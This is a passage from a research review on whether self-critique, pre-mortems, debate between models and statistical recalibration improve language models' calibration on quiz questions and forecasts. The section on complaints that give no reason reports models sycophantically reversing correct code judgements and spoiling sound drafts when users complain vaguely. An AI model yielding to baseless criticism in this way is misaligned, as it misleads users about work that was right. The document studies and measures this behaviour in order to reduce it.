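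Averaged over the four models and repeated rounds, calibration improved slightly on maths and got worse on factual questions. These averages hide a split between the models. Llama grew less confident on every benchmark as the rounds went on, and Qwen grew more confident, although both had received the same instructions. Zong and colleagues conclude that repeated self-critique amplifies tendencies that each model already has. If the objections themselves had been driving the changes, one would expect confidence to fall mainly in the wrong answers of both models. (Language models also tend to trust an answer more when it appears as their own, which may make them lenient critics.)

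### Training on critiques written with the solution

Zong and colleagues got better results by training models on critiques from a teacher model that had the reference solutions. A student model first answered 2,000 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The teacher, GPT-4o, then compared each response with the reference solution and wrote a critique explaining whether the confidence was too high, too low or about right. They trained the student to produce that critique from the question, its own answer and its stated confidence. In the test, the student had no reference solution.

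On StrategyQA, this training lowered Qwen's ECE for confidence from 0.226 to 0.179 and raised its AUROC from 0.612 to 0.644. Better answers may explain much of the fall in ECE, since accuracy rose by 3.9 points, which would account for most of the 4.7-point fall if Qwen was overconfident at every confidence level. The percentages fit a test of 229 questions, so the gain in accuracy is nine more right answers, and chance could explain some of it. On ComparisonQA's single-fact questions, training barely changed the ECE (0.195 to 0.194).

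The reference solution gives the teacher information that the student lacks. A model that criticizes its own answer uses the same knowledge that produced the answer, so it may miss a mistake that comes from that knowledge. A teacher with the solution can object to high confidence mainly where the answer is wrong. From many such critiques, the student can learn what its reasoning tends to look like when it has made an error.

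The researchers also trained Qwen without written critiques, teaching it to state 80% confidence in answers that had been right and 20% in those that had been wrong. This lowered its ECE on StrategyQA to 0.193 and achieved about 70% of the full method's improvement, so much of that improvement comes from just knowing which answers are right. The written explanations seem to add something, particularly on new kinds of question. On the maths problems in MATH-Perturb, Qwen's ECE was 0.571 after training on StrategyQA critiques, compared with 0.609 without training and 0.625 after the simpler training on StrategyQA.

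### A second look by newer models

Tests of newer models are few and small. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Each model gave an answer and its confidence, then in a separate call estimated the probability that this fixed answer was true. The models were not asked for objections, so the experiment shows the effect of reconsideration alone.

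The second judgement was worse calibrated in both models. DeepSeek Flash's ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.133, because its average confidence was only 78% although 91% of its answers were right. Claude Sonnet 5's ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.075. The AUROC fell slightly for DeepSeek Flash (0.956 to 0.920) and rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.937 to 0.959), but the models gave only nine and eight wrong answers respectively, so these differences mean little.

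Meyer and colleagues also reworded the request for a second judgement without changing its meaning, which moved confidence by 4 to 8 points per answer on average. If a critique prompt changes confidence by a similar amount, the change may therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than the critique, and researchers can't distinguish the two by testing a single prompt.

They also had each model answer the same questions three more times. All three new answers repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine mistakes and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. This suggests why a model often misses its own mistakes, since a critique based on the same knowledge is unlikely to expose a misconception this stable.

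The newer models had little overconfidence to correct on these easy questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Across 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. When models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their confidence was 34%, but their guesses had a 10% chance of being right. When the margin was 20 years, their confidence was 80% and the chance was 92%. A critique that lowered confidence on every question would improve calibration on the one-year guesses and worsen it on the 20-year guesses.

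Michael and colleagues cite research on people to suggest that prompting models to criticise their own answers might improve calibration, but they did not test this. As evidence, they report that reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on the age-at-death questions, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. The two groups differ in many other ways, so reflection may not be the cause.

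### Asking for several answers first

Making the model name other possible answers before it settles on a probability has worked better. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for several guesses in one response, each with a probability. On one set of questions, an early Claude model's ECE was 0.204 with one guess, 0.134 with two and 0.048 with four. On another set, it was 0.072 with either one guess or four.

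Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, trace the idea to the 1984 experiments on considering the opposite. They extended it by asking the model for every possible answer, with probabilities that add up to 100%. On open-ended questions, the model could assign some probability to "none of the above". The table shows average results (ECE, then AUROC) on three multiple-choice benchmarks, two of them medical.

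| Model | One answer | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263, 0.648 | 0.178, 0.734 | 0.136, 0.760 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241, 0.689 | 0.195, 0.707 | 0.143, 0.733 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313, 0.656 | 0.302, 0.645 | 0.171, 0.680 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425, 0.658 | 0.393, 0.655 | 0.202, 0.670 |

Accuracy stayed within about a point, so ECE fell because confidence changed, not because the answers improved. The full distribution also raised AUROC in all four models, which a uniform cut in confidence could not do. This is therefore better evidence than most results on self-critique.

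Much of the improvement in calibration comes from simply dividing each rating by the total. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4.1 rate each option without requiring the ratings to total 100%, its ECE was 0.223. Dividing by the total cut that to 0.109, lower than when the model balanced the probabilities itself, and raised the AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750. This division is McKenzie's formula with full weight on the alternatives. But on open-ended questions it lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674, and the model did better by balancing the probabilities itself.

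The method depends on the model's ability to think of the serious alternatives. Without a "none of the above" option, Qwen3-4B's ECE on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501, because the model had to spread 100% over the few answers it could name. Wang and colleagues found that the approach is less suitable when the possible answers are hard to predict. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, on which the full distribution gave Qwen3-4B a worse ECE and Brier score than a single confidence estimate. A wrong solution to such a problem usually gives no clue to the right number. Jhang also notes that in experiments by Tian and colleagues, asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one raised its ECE on TriviaQA but lowered it on two other benchmarks.

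Jhang's own experiments cover more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model judged how likely a statement was before and after reading a sentence that made it more or less likely. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of probabilities at the extremes in all 15 set-ups, by 7 to 39 percentage points. It also made some models respond less to the new sentence, by up to 14 points. Nobody knows the true probabilities of these statements, so the experiments can't show whether the less extreme probabilities were better calibrated.

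### "Could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong* (2025), the psychologist Thomas Hills proposed a much shorter prompt, the question in the title. He put it to ChatGPT-4o in three situations where the model's first answer was likely to be flawed. In one, the model had matched words such as "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "office" to John. Asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes.

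The second case was a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented to test whether models recognize what they don't know. ChatGPT-4o first chose a patient profile and justified the choice by analogy with real medicine. After the prompt, it said the disorder appeared to be fictional. The third case concerned the "too much choice" effect, in which people with more options find it harder to choose. ChatGPT-4o first described the effect as an established finding and mentioned failed replications and critical meta-analyses only after the prompt. One of those meta-analyses had put the average effect at virtually zero.

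Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The replies show that a model's first answer can omit relevant counter-evidence that is available to the model, as happens when people search their memory selectively. The invented organ is the best example because the objection is specific and decisive.

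Hills assessed the content of the replies. The models gave no probabilities, and Hills did not score their answers before and after the prompt, so the demonstrations do not measure calibration. None of the first answers was sound, either. In all three cases, ChatGPT-4o's reply began with an admission that it could be wrong. If it does the same after a correct answer, the admission should not change anyone's confidence.

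## Experiments in which language models forecast events

Forecasting is a strict test of whether objections improve calibration, because a model can't have seen the outcome of a future event in training, as it may have seen the answer to a trivia question. Once the outcome is known, researchers can compute a Brier score from the model's probability without judging how good the critique was. They also can't stop the model's revisions once it reaches the right answer, as happened in some early studies of self-correction, while the outcome is unknown.

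A yes-or-no forecast can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a confident forecast is far from 50% in either direction. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too extreme. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a useful forecaster has to score lower than that.

To save time, researchers often test models on past events that occurred after their training data ends. If a model can search the web, it may find later news that reveals the outcome. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system from the hedge fund Bridgewater and estimate that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained such news. Removing every suspicious-looking response changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leaks probably explain little of the system's performance.

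### Thirty-eight prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series. One question was whether Ukraine would regain Crimea before the end of 2024, and another was whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later. The models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) had training data that ended by July 2024 and couldn't search for news. The outcomes came in December.

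The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added to it or reworded it. Several asked for objections. The pre-mortem prompt told the model to imagine that the event had definitely happened, then that it definitely hadn't, and to explain each outcome. Human pre-mortems usually cover only failure. The self-critique prompt told the model to explain its reasoning, look for errors or omissions, and revise its answer if it found a mistake. Others asked for pros and cons or a three-turn debate between two skilled opponents, and one only warned against overconfidence.

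The table shows how far the forecasts were from 50% on average, and how much the Brier score changed from the control, where a negative change is an improvement. The last column gives the standard deviation of that change across individual forecasts.

| Added instruction | Mean distance from 50% | Change in Brier score | Spread of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.134 | – | – |
| Read the question again | 0.133 | −0.005 | 0.092 |
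| Warning about overconfidence | 0.137 | 0.000 | 0.070 |
| Simulated debate | 0.139 | −0.003 | 0.147 |
| Pros and cons | 0.152 | −0.009 | 0.111 |
| Pre-mortem | 0.154 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| Self-critique | 0.165 | −0.004 | 0.141 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.172 | −0.011 | 0.128 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 0.175 | +0.033 | 0.153 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.199 | +0.030 | 0.172 |

Only the last two prompts had a significant effect compared with the control, and both made forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt was an instruction to start from a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information. The other was to write five candidate answers, weigh their strengths and weaknesses, and select one. Asking for several answers had improved calibration on quiz questions, but in that case the model divided its confidence among them instead of selecting one.

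The null results for objections are not very precise. The pre-mortem's 95% interval runs from about −0.019 to +0.003, so the data are compatible with a useful gain or a slight loss. In a simpler analysis, which treated all the forecasts as independent, the pre-mortem improved the score by 0.013 (p = 0.019), but this was no longer significant after correction for the number of prompts (p = 0.089). The simpler analysis probably overstates the evidence, because the four models answered the same 100 questions. (In the main analysis, the paper seems to correct its p-values twice. The pre-mortem's p should be 0.14 before correction and 0.40 after it, where the paper gives 0.40 and 0.77. None of the objection prompts is significant either way.)

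### More extreme, but not reliably better

Both prompts moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, although people usually recommend these exercises as a way to become less sure. The average distance from 50% rose from 13.4 points to 15.4 with the pre-mortem and to 16.5 with self-critique.

The objections may have contributed little to this change, because step-by-step reasoning without objections moved forecasts to 17.2 points from 50%. The self-critique prompt also begins by asking for reasoning at each stage, so step-by-step reasoning is a fairer comparison than the control. Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, adding a review made forecasts slightly less extreme and their Brier score 0.007 worse, which could easily be due to chance.

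The averages also don't show how much individual forecasts moved. Near 50%, moving a forecast by 10 points changes its Brier score by about 0.10, so the last column of the table roughly shows how far forecasts typically moved. The simulated debate hardly changed the average distance from 50%, but it moved individual forecasts by roughly 15 points, making some better and others worse. The pre-mortem moved them by about 11 points, and just repeating the question moved them by about 9, so any change to the prompt might have produced much of the pre-mortem's effect on individual forecasts.

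More extreme forecasts should score better if they are calibrated. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

which falls as p moves away from 0.5. The means and standard deviations that Schoenegger and colleagues published are enough to work out how much. If forecasts had been calibrated under both prompts, those made with self-critique would have scored about 0.018 better than the control's, but they scored only 0.004 better. The Bayesian prompt's would have scored 0.027 better, but they scored 0.030 worse. Most of the extra confidence was therefore unjustified. The pre-mortem shows no such problem, since its forecasts would have scored 0.003 better and actually scored 0.008 better.

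### Combined prompts and reasoning models

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two models trained to reason before answering, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts significantly improved forecasts. Combining the pre-mortem with a request to imagine different scenarios raised the Brier score by 0.004. A prompt that also included base rates and pros and cons lowered it by 0.009.

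The prompt closest to considering the opposite came from earlier research. The model listed and rated reasons for "no", did the same for "yes", gave an initial probability, considered whether it was too confident or not confident enough, and then gave a final figure. The score again changed by +0.004. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, wrote a prompt that had the model give odds under several related assumptions, which made the score significantly worse (+0.023).

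The combined prompts' failure is more convincing because the researchers built them from instructions that had done well on the same 100 questions, which gave them an advantage in this test.

All six models have since been superseded, and newer ones may respond differently to objections, although the results for o1 and o1-mini were much like the others. The models also had little information without news, and their average Brier scores of 0.207 to 0.227 were not far below the 0.25 for always saying 50%. When Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, it scored 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it, a far larger improvement than the best one from an objection prompt.

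### Naming the disputed questions in advance

An objection should change a forecast only if the forecast depends on the point in dispute. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify such points beforehand. They define a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts differ and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

GPT-5 nano made about 30 forecasts for each of 15 events on the forecasting platform Metaculus, running new web searches every time. GPT-5.4 nano made nine forecasts for each of 59 games in a US college basketball tournament, using a fixed set of scouting reports. All the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. A model then compared forecasts of the same event in pairs and listed the factual questions on which they differed.

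Separately, a model tried to name these questions without seeing any forecasts. For Metaculus, GPT-5.4 received 11 different prompts, including a pre-mortem and a devil's advocate exercise. For basketball, GPT-5.4 nano received five prompts and all the scouting reports used in its forecasts.

The researchers took up to 25 questions from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the share of groups that contained questions from both lists. For comparison, they shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from.

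| Events | Groups with questions from both lists | After shuffling | Events below their own shuffled figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 |

One question named in advance for a game between Iowa State and Kentucky was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts actually differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

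An overlap below the shuffled figure is less damning than it sounds, because shuffling produces two lists drawn from the same pool. Any consistent difference between the original lists, including how specific the questions are, therefore puts the overlap below the shuffled figure. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific questions, the gap for basketball shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the shuffled figure fell. The overlap itself stayed at about 17%.

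The result also held for the open-weight models Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, though the size of the gap varied. Models were at most slightly better at naming the disputes in their own forecasts than in another model's. Part of the gap for Metaculus may be because GPT-5.4 hadn't seen the web pages used in the forecasts, but that can't explain the result for basketball. The researchers pooled the questions from all 11 Metaculus prompts, so the overlap doesn't show how well the pre-mortem worked by itself.

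This suggests how objections could fail to change a forecast, though the study did not test the idea. A model might list "the airline could run short of cash" as a reason its bankruptcy forecast might be wrong. If all its forecasts already make the same assumption about cash and differ over what a rival's bankruptcy implies, the objection would look thoughtful but give the model no reason to change its probability.

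Two things weaken this inference. First, the overlap counts every question equally, so the model might have named the few that matter most and missed many trivial ones. Reber and colleagues mention a separate benchmark, CruxBench, which measures how much the answer to a model's chosen question would move a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a time at random, so models aren't very good at finding the important questions either. Second, disagreement between a model's forecasts shows where it is inconsistent, which may not be where it is wrong. If all 30 forecasts share a false assumption, the most useful objection is to that assumption, which none of them disputes.

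Objections may be more relevant when the critic reads a finished forecast first. The figure for questions extracted from a single basketball forecast was much closer to the shuffled figure (18.8% against 25.1%), and for Metaculus the two figures matched.

### Forecasters that read each other's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions. Each group was either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one model. After making a forecast, each model read the other two forecasts and their reasoning, reviewed its own, and gave an updated probability. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

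| Group | Background information | Brier score before → after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.162 → 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.153 → 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.171 → 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Three copies | Different for each | 0.169 → 0.170 | 0.90 |

Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve their forecasts, as the theory of debate between identical agents predicts. They received the same instructions to review their reasoning as the mixed groups, so review alone was not enough. The evidence that mixed groups improve is modest. Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and a simple correction would raise the p-value from 0.014 to 0.056. They also saw no consistent change in the calibration curves, so the improvement in the Brier score can't be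 credited to better calibration.

Alur and colleagues built a system that makes ten independent forecasts of each event, and its gains from review also depended on new information. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten had 0.1140. When another model read all ten and produced its own forecast, the score was 0.1168, worse than the plain average. The researchers found that this model gave too much weight to outliers. When the model could run new searches to settle disagreements, and the system accepted only its high-confidence revisions, the score improved to 0.1125.

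### Correcting forecasts with a formula

Statistical recalibration changes the probabilities without reconsidering the events. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds of the forecast:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast, q is the corrected one, and a and b are usually fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. Forecasts move away from 50% if a is greater than 1 and towards 50% if a is between 0 and 1. Either way, using the same a and b for all forecasts leaves the AUROC unchanged.

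Alur and colleagues fixed a at √3 and b at zero, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. This cut the Brier score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about four times the gain from the reviewing model with new searches. The correction worked because the forecasts were too cautious, so objections that made the system less confident would have worsened its calibration.

Fitted corrections have produced larger gains. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and its ECE from 0.104 to 0.034, while its AUROC stayed at 0.723. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that correction lowered the Brier scores of four models by 0.077 to 0.102. These models had no special training for the paper's forecasting task. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.200 after correction, so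 its original score must have been worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always forecasting 50%.

A correction that helps one forecaster can hurt another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that Platt scaling made a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search slightly worse. They also asked the forecaster related questions, such as the probability that the event would not happen, and gave all the forecasts to a second model to reconcile. A model not trained for this task made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. A small model trained on past outcomes improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when it couldn't read the forecaster's reasoning. The reasoning therefore contained useful information about which forecasts to change, but the model needed training to use it.

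| Method | Source | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem prompt | Schoenegger and colleagues | −0.008 (not significant) |
| Self-critique prompt | Schoenegger and colleagues | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Deliberation, three different models, same information | Schneider and Schramm | −0.009 |
| Review of ten forecasts, no new search | Alur and colleagues | +0.003 |
| Review of ten forecasts, with new searches | Alur and colleagues | −0.002 |
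| Average of ten forecasts | Alur and colleagues | −0.004 |
| Average of ten forecasts | Yuan and colleagues | −0.010 |
| Recalibration, fixed | Alur and colleagues | −0.006 |
| Recalibration | Yuan and colleagues | +0.003 |
| Recalibration, Claude Sonnet 4 | *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* | −0.017 |
| Reconciliation by a trained model | Yuan and colleagues | −0.014 |

These changes are only roughly comparable because the studies used different questions and started from different scores. For the reviews of ten forecasts, the change is measured from the forecasts' plain average. Recalibration usually improved scores more than objections or deliberation did, but it depends on knowing which way the forecaster errs, and this can vary within a single benchmark. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from the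 prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the statistics database DBnomics, so its developers also tried a separate adjustment for each source.

Outcomes can also be used to train the forecaster itself. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers rewarded a model according to how well its probabilities scored once outcomes were known. They tried several scoring rules, and every trained version had a lower Brier score and ECE than the original model on 965 new questions.

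## Experiments with debating models and outside challenges

A model that criticizes its own answer can draw only on its own knowledge. An opponent or a user may know something the model doesn't, so their objections could be more informative. Those objections may also sway the model without giving it a good reason, because debate instructions push it towards winning and its training may push it towards agreeing with users.

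### Bets on winning a debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The motions were about policy, such as whether G20 countries should join a single carbon market, and the researchers assigned the sides. Each model wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory before seeing its opponent's speech from that round. It had therefore seen no opposing speeches when it placed its first bet and two when it placed its last.

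In other runs, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally able. Some runs added another instruction. The table shows the average bets as percentages.

| Opponent and instructions | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates in which both closing bets exceeded 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| A copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
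| A copy, with a note that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| A copy, with public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| A copy, with a prompt to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | – |

One side wins each debate, so debaters' bets on their own chance of winning should average 50%. Any higher average is overconfidence. In debates between different models, overconfidence grew from 23 percentage points to 33. Measuring this doesn't require a judge, which is useful because the six AI judges were unanimous in only 38% of the debates, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of them. But without reliable winners, we can't measure discrimination, meaning whether the models that bet most won more often.

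Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to be more than 75% likely to win. Both bets can't be correct, but both can be reasonable, because each model has read its own latest speech and not its opponent's, just as two poker players with strong hands can both expect to win. Over many debates, reasonable bets should still average 50%, so the average bet is better evidence of overconfidence than the 61.7% of debates in which both sides bet above 75%.

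The rise among models that knew the odds were even is less general than it looks. More than half of it came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which opened at 36% and 43% and closed at 54% and 62%. Two others, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, closed where they had opened, at about 50%. (The prompt printed for the public bets also states that the odds are exactly 50%, although the description of that condition leaves this out. If the models received the printed prompt, stating the odds did not always bring their opening bets down to 50%.)

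### What the bets measure

A model's bet on winning is a forecast of how a judge will rule, so the bet could be high even if the model assigns a low probability to its side of the motion being right. The rise therefore shows poor calibration about the model's own performance, which may differ from its calibration about facts.

The betting rules also gave models no incentive to be honest. As Prasad and Nguyen describe them, the winner takes both stakes. If a model bets x, its opponent bets y, and its chance of winning is p, its expected profit is

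py − (1 − p)x

A model can win only what its opponent bet, so raising its own bet only increases its possible loss, and the most profitable bet is always zero. In practice, most models seem to have treated the bet as a probability, as the researchers intended. When a model's private notes gave a figure, its bet did not match that figure in 9% of cases in debates between different models, and in 20% when bets were public.

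Having an assigned side probably explains much of the rise. The rebuttal template has sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and the closing speech template calls for an explanation of why any losses don't undermine the case. Each model placed its bet just after writing such a speech, and people who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely. The prompt to consider why the opponent could win reduced the rise from 11.1 points to 3.1. It lowered final confidence less, leaving it at 70%, because those debates opened with higher bets.

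Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled reduced the rise to 6.7 points. People also show some overconfidence in this setting. In a 2007 study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters, who also argue assigned sides, put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

The experiment lacks a condition in which a model writes all three speeches without reading any from an opponent, so it is unclear whether the opposing arguments raised confidence, had no effect, or lowered it by less than the model's own speeches raised it.

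### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues studied debates in which models exchange answers and none has a side to defend. Five copies of a model debated questions from seven benchmarks and then voted. For comparison, the researchers took a vote on the opening answers, without debate. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
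| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but most of the gain came from having five answers instead of one. Voting on the answers without debate had the highest average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. This broadly fits the martingale theorem, according to which debate between identical agents shouldn't make them more accurate on average.

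Simple arithmetic problems account for nearly all of Qwen's gap between voting and debate. Without them, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with two rounds of debate, while Llama still does better with voting, by 69.7% to 67.2%. On the arithmetic problems, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and the vote was right 99% of the time, but accuracy was 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. If the agents had only converged, their vote should have become about as accurate as a single agent. The drop to 67% suggests that they also gave up right answers.

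Debate scored higher than the vote in a few conditions. When the researchers gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%. The percentages fit a test of 272 questions, so the difference is five questions. With roles such as mathematician and lawyer on school maths problems, the vote scored 93.7% and debate scored 80.3%.

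Rules that protected the majority's answer also helped. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in another they switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. These rules raised Qwen's five-round average from 71% to 75% and 76%, still below the vote without debate. Only a version that locked in right answers as soon as an agent gave them did better (83%), but it required the researchers to know the right answers, as some early studies of self-correction did.

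These figures all measure accuracy. Choi and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their experiments do not show whether debate changes calibration. Using the share of agents that agree as a substitute for confidence would be risky after a debate, because agents can come to agree without becoming more accurate.

### Diverse answers and shared confidence

Zhu and colleagues changed which answers enter the debate and how much weight each gets. Across six reasoning benchmarks, their methods consistently beat ordinary debate and voting.

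The first change needs no training. The researchers sample more answers than they need, then keep a set with as many different answers as possible, so that it is more likely to include the right one. They had noticed that debates helped more when the opening answers differed, which happened more often on harder questions.

Choosing the most varied answers should help less on easy questions. Suppose a model gives ten answers, eight right and two wrong in different ways. A random five would contain four right answers on average, but the most varied five would contain both wrong answers and only three right ones. The proof that diversity helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises. That assumption is doubtful when the model usually gets a question right, because most of the additional different answers are then wrong.

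For the second change, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to attach a confidence to each answer. Apart from scaling constants, the reward for a confidence of w is

z log(w) + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike the bets on winning a debate, this reward makes honesty the best policy. A model that is right 70% of the time earns −0.61 on average by saying 70% and −0.76 by saying 90%. Further training rewarded right answers as well, to teach agents to make use of one another's confidence. Earlier studies had attached statistically corrected confidence scores to the answers and found limited gains, perhaps because the agents had never learned what to do with the scores.

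The comparison with debate and voting again concerns answer quality. The reward targets calibration directly, but any improvement in calibration would come from training on questions with known answers rather than from hearing objections.

### Complaints that give no reason

A user can also challenge a model without offering any argument, by asking "are you certain?" or saying that the work is wrong. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested the effect of such challenges on five Gemini models, the newest of which was Gemini 4.0 Argon. In the code review experiment, a model judged whether code met each of its requirements, read a complaint that identified no failing case, and judged again.

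Confidence fell indiscriminately, by about the same amount on satisfied and unsatisfied requirements, though the strongest models lost more confidence on the satisfied ones. The models also reversed 12.2% (744 of 6,074) of correct judgements that a requirement was satisfied, with rates ranging from 8.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 17.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The complaint contained no information here, because the code received it whether or not the code was faulty. A real user probably complains more often about faulty code, so some loss of confidence could be sensible. If complaints are three times as common when a requirement isn't met, confidence of 95% should fall to 86%, and confidence of 60% to 33%. So a model that starts out nearly certain of the satisfied requirements and less sure of the others should usually lose fewer percentage points on the satisfied ones, but these models did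 not.

### Recording claims before the challenge

Bui's remedy is to have the model privately list the main claims behind its work before it sees the user's reply, along with its confidence in each claim and the evidence, such as a test that the code passed. If its confidence in a claim is at least 50% and the user's complaint is vague, the model should keep the work and ask which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it should run a check. It should change the work only where its confidence, after any checks, is below 50%.

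With the list and the rule, the models reversed 1 of 6,130 correct judgements, or 0.02%. The rule is to keep work they are sure of when a complaint is vague, so this figure mainly shows that they followed it.

Bui attributes the gain to writing the list before the complaint. The evidence is a test of the five models, each with 15 sound reports or calculations that received mistaken criticism and 5 flawed ones that received a valid correction.

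| What the model did | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Replied without a list | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Wrote the list after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Wrote the list before, without confidence levels | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 |
| Wrote the list before, with confidence levels | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

A list written after the criticism helped little, presumably because the model's assessment of its work had already shifted toward the critic's. But a list written beforehand without confidence levels helped barely more. That version also had a different rule, to change only the claims that the user's message contradicts, and a vague complaint could seem to contradict all of them. Writing the list before the criticism is therefore not enough, and the wording of the rule may matter as much as the timing.

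A rule without a list can also prevent most spoiled drafts and reversals. In another run of the same test, an instruction to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence reduced spoiled drafts from 35 of 75 to 4, and the full method reduced them to zero. In code review, the instruction alone prevented 62% to 93% of reversals, depending on the model and benchmark, although Bui concludes that both parts are necessary. Even a placebo instruction of similar length nearly halved one model's reversals on one benchmark, from 11.0% to 5.9%.

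A model that ignores all criticism will never change a right answer to a wrong one, so a fair test has to include valid criticism. Bui used 476 hard exam questions, half of which the model had got right, and averaged the share of right answers kept with the share of wrong answers corrected. A model that ignores the user scores 50%. When the criticism gave no reason, four models without a list scored 25.6%, 42.9%, 48.5% and 54.6%, so three of them did worse than if they had ignored it. They scored 56.9% to 71.6% when given a concrete hint, which was valid when the original answer was wrong and invalid when it was right.

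The list and rule raised the scores with hints to between 63.0% and 79.0%, only 0.2 to 3.0 points above the stand-firm instruction alone. In a test on finished programs, where hidden tests determined whether a complaint was valid, all four models made fewer mistaken reversals but also made no edit in response to a larger share of valid complaints. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share rose from 17% to 38%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from resisting complaints in general rather than from better distinguishing good complaints from bad ones.

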